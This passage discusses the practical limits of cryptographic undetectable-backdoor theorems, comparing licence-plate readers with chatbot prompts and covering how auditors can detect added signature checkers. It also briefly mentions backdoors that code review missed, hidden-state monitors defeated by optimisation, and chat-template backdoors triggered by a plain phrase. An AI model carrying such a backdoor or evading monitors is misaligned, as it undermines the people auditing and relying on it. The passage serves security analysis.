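A theorem about undetectability shows that some backdoors can escape every efficient test of a certain kind, but not that a given attacker can hide one in a licence-plate reader. A driver at a gate, for instance, would struggle to use a digital signature as the trigger. The signature has to be exact, and the driver controls only what is on the car, while distance, lighting and the camera all affect the pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would let the trigger survive some disturbance. Loan applications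 and chatbot prompts are easier targets because they reach the model exactly as typed.

The proofs also don't account for evidence that a real auditor may have. If the uploader added a signature checker to a well-known model, an auditor who compared the uploaded computation graph with the original developer's would see the extra operations. The theorems also don't affect the proof that users in a batch can't influence each other, because that proof doesn't involve looking for a trigger.

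Most attackers don't need cryptography. Code reviewers missed backdoors made of ordinary arithmetic, and researchers have defeated some hidden-state monitors by optimising models to evade them. The backdoored chat templates in Düzgün's scan responded to a plain phrase that anyone could read in the file.
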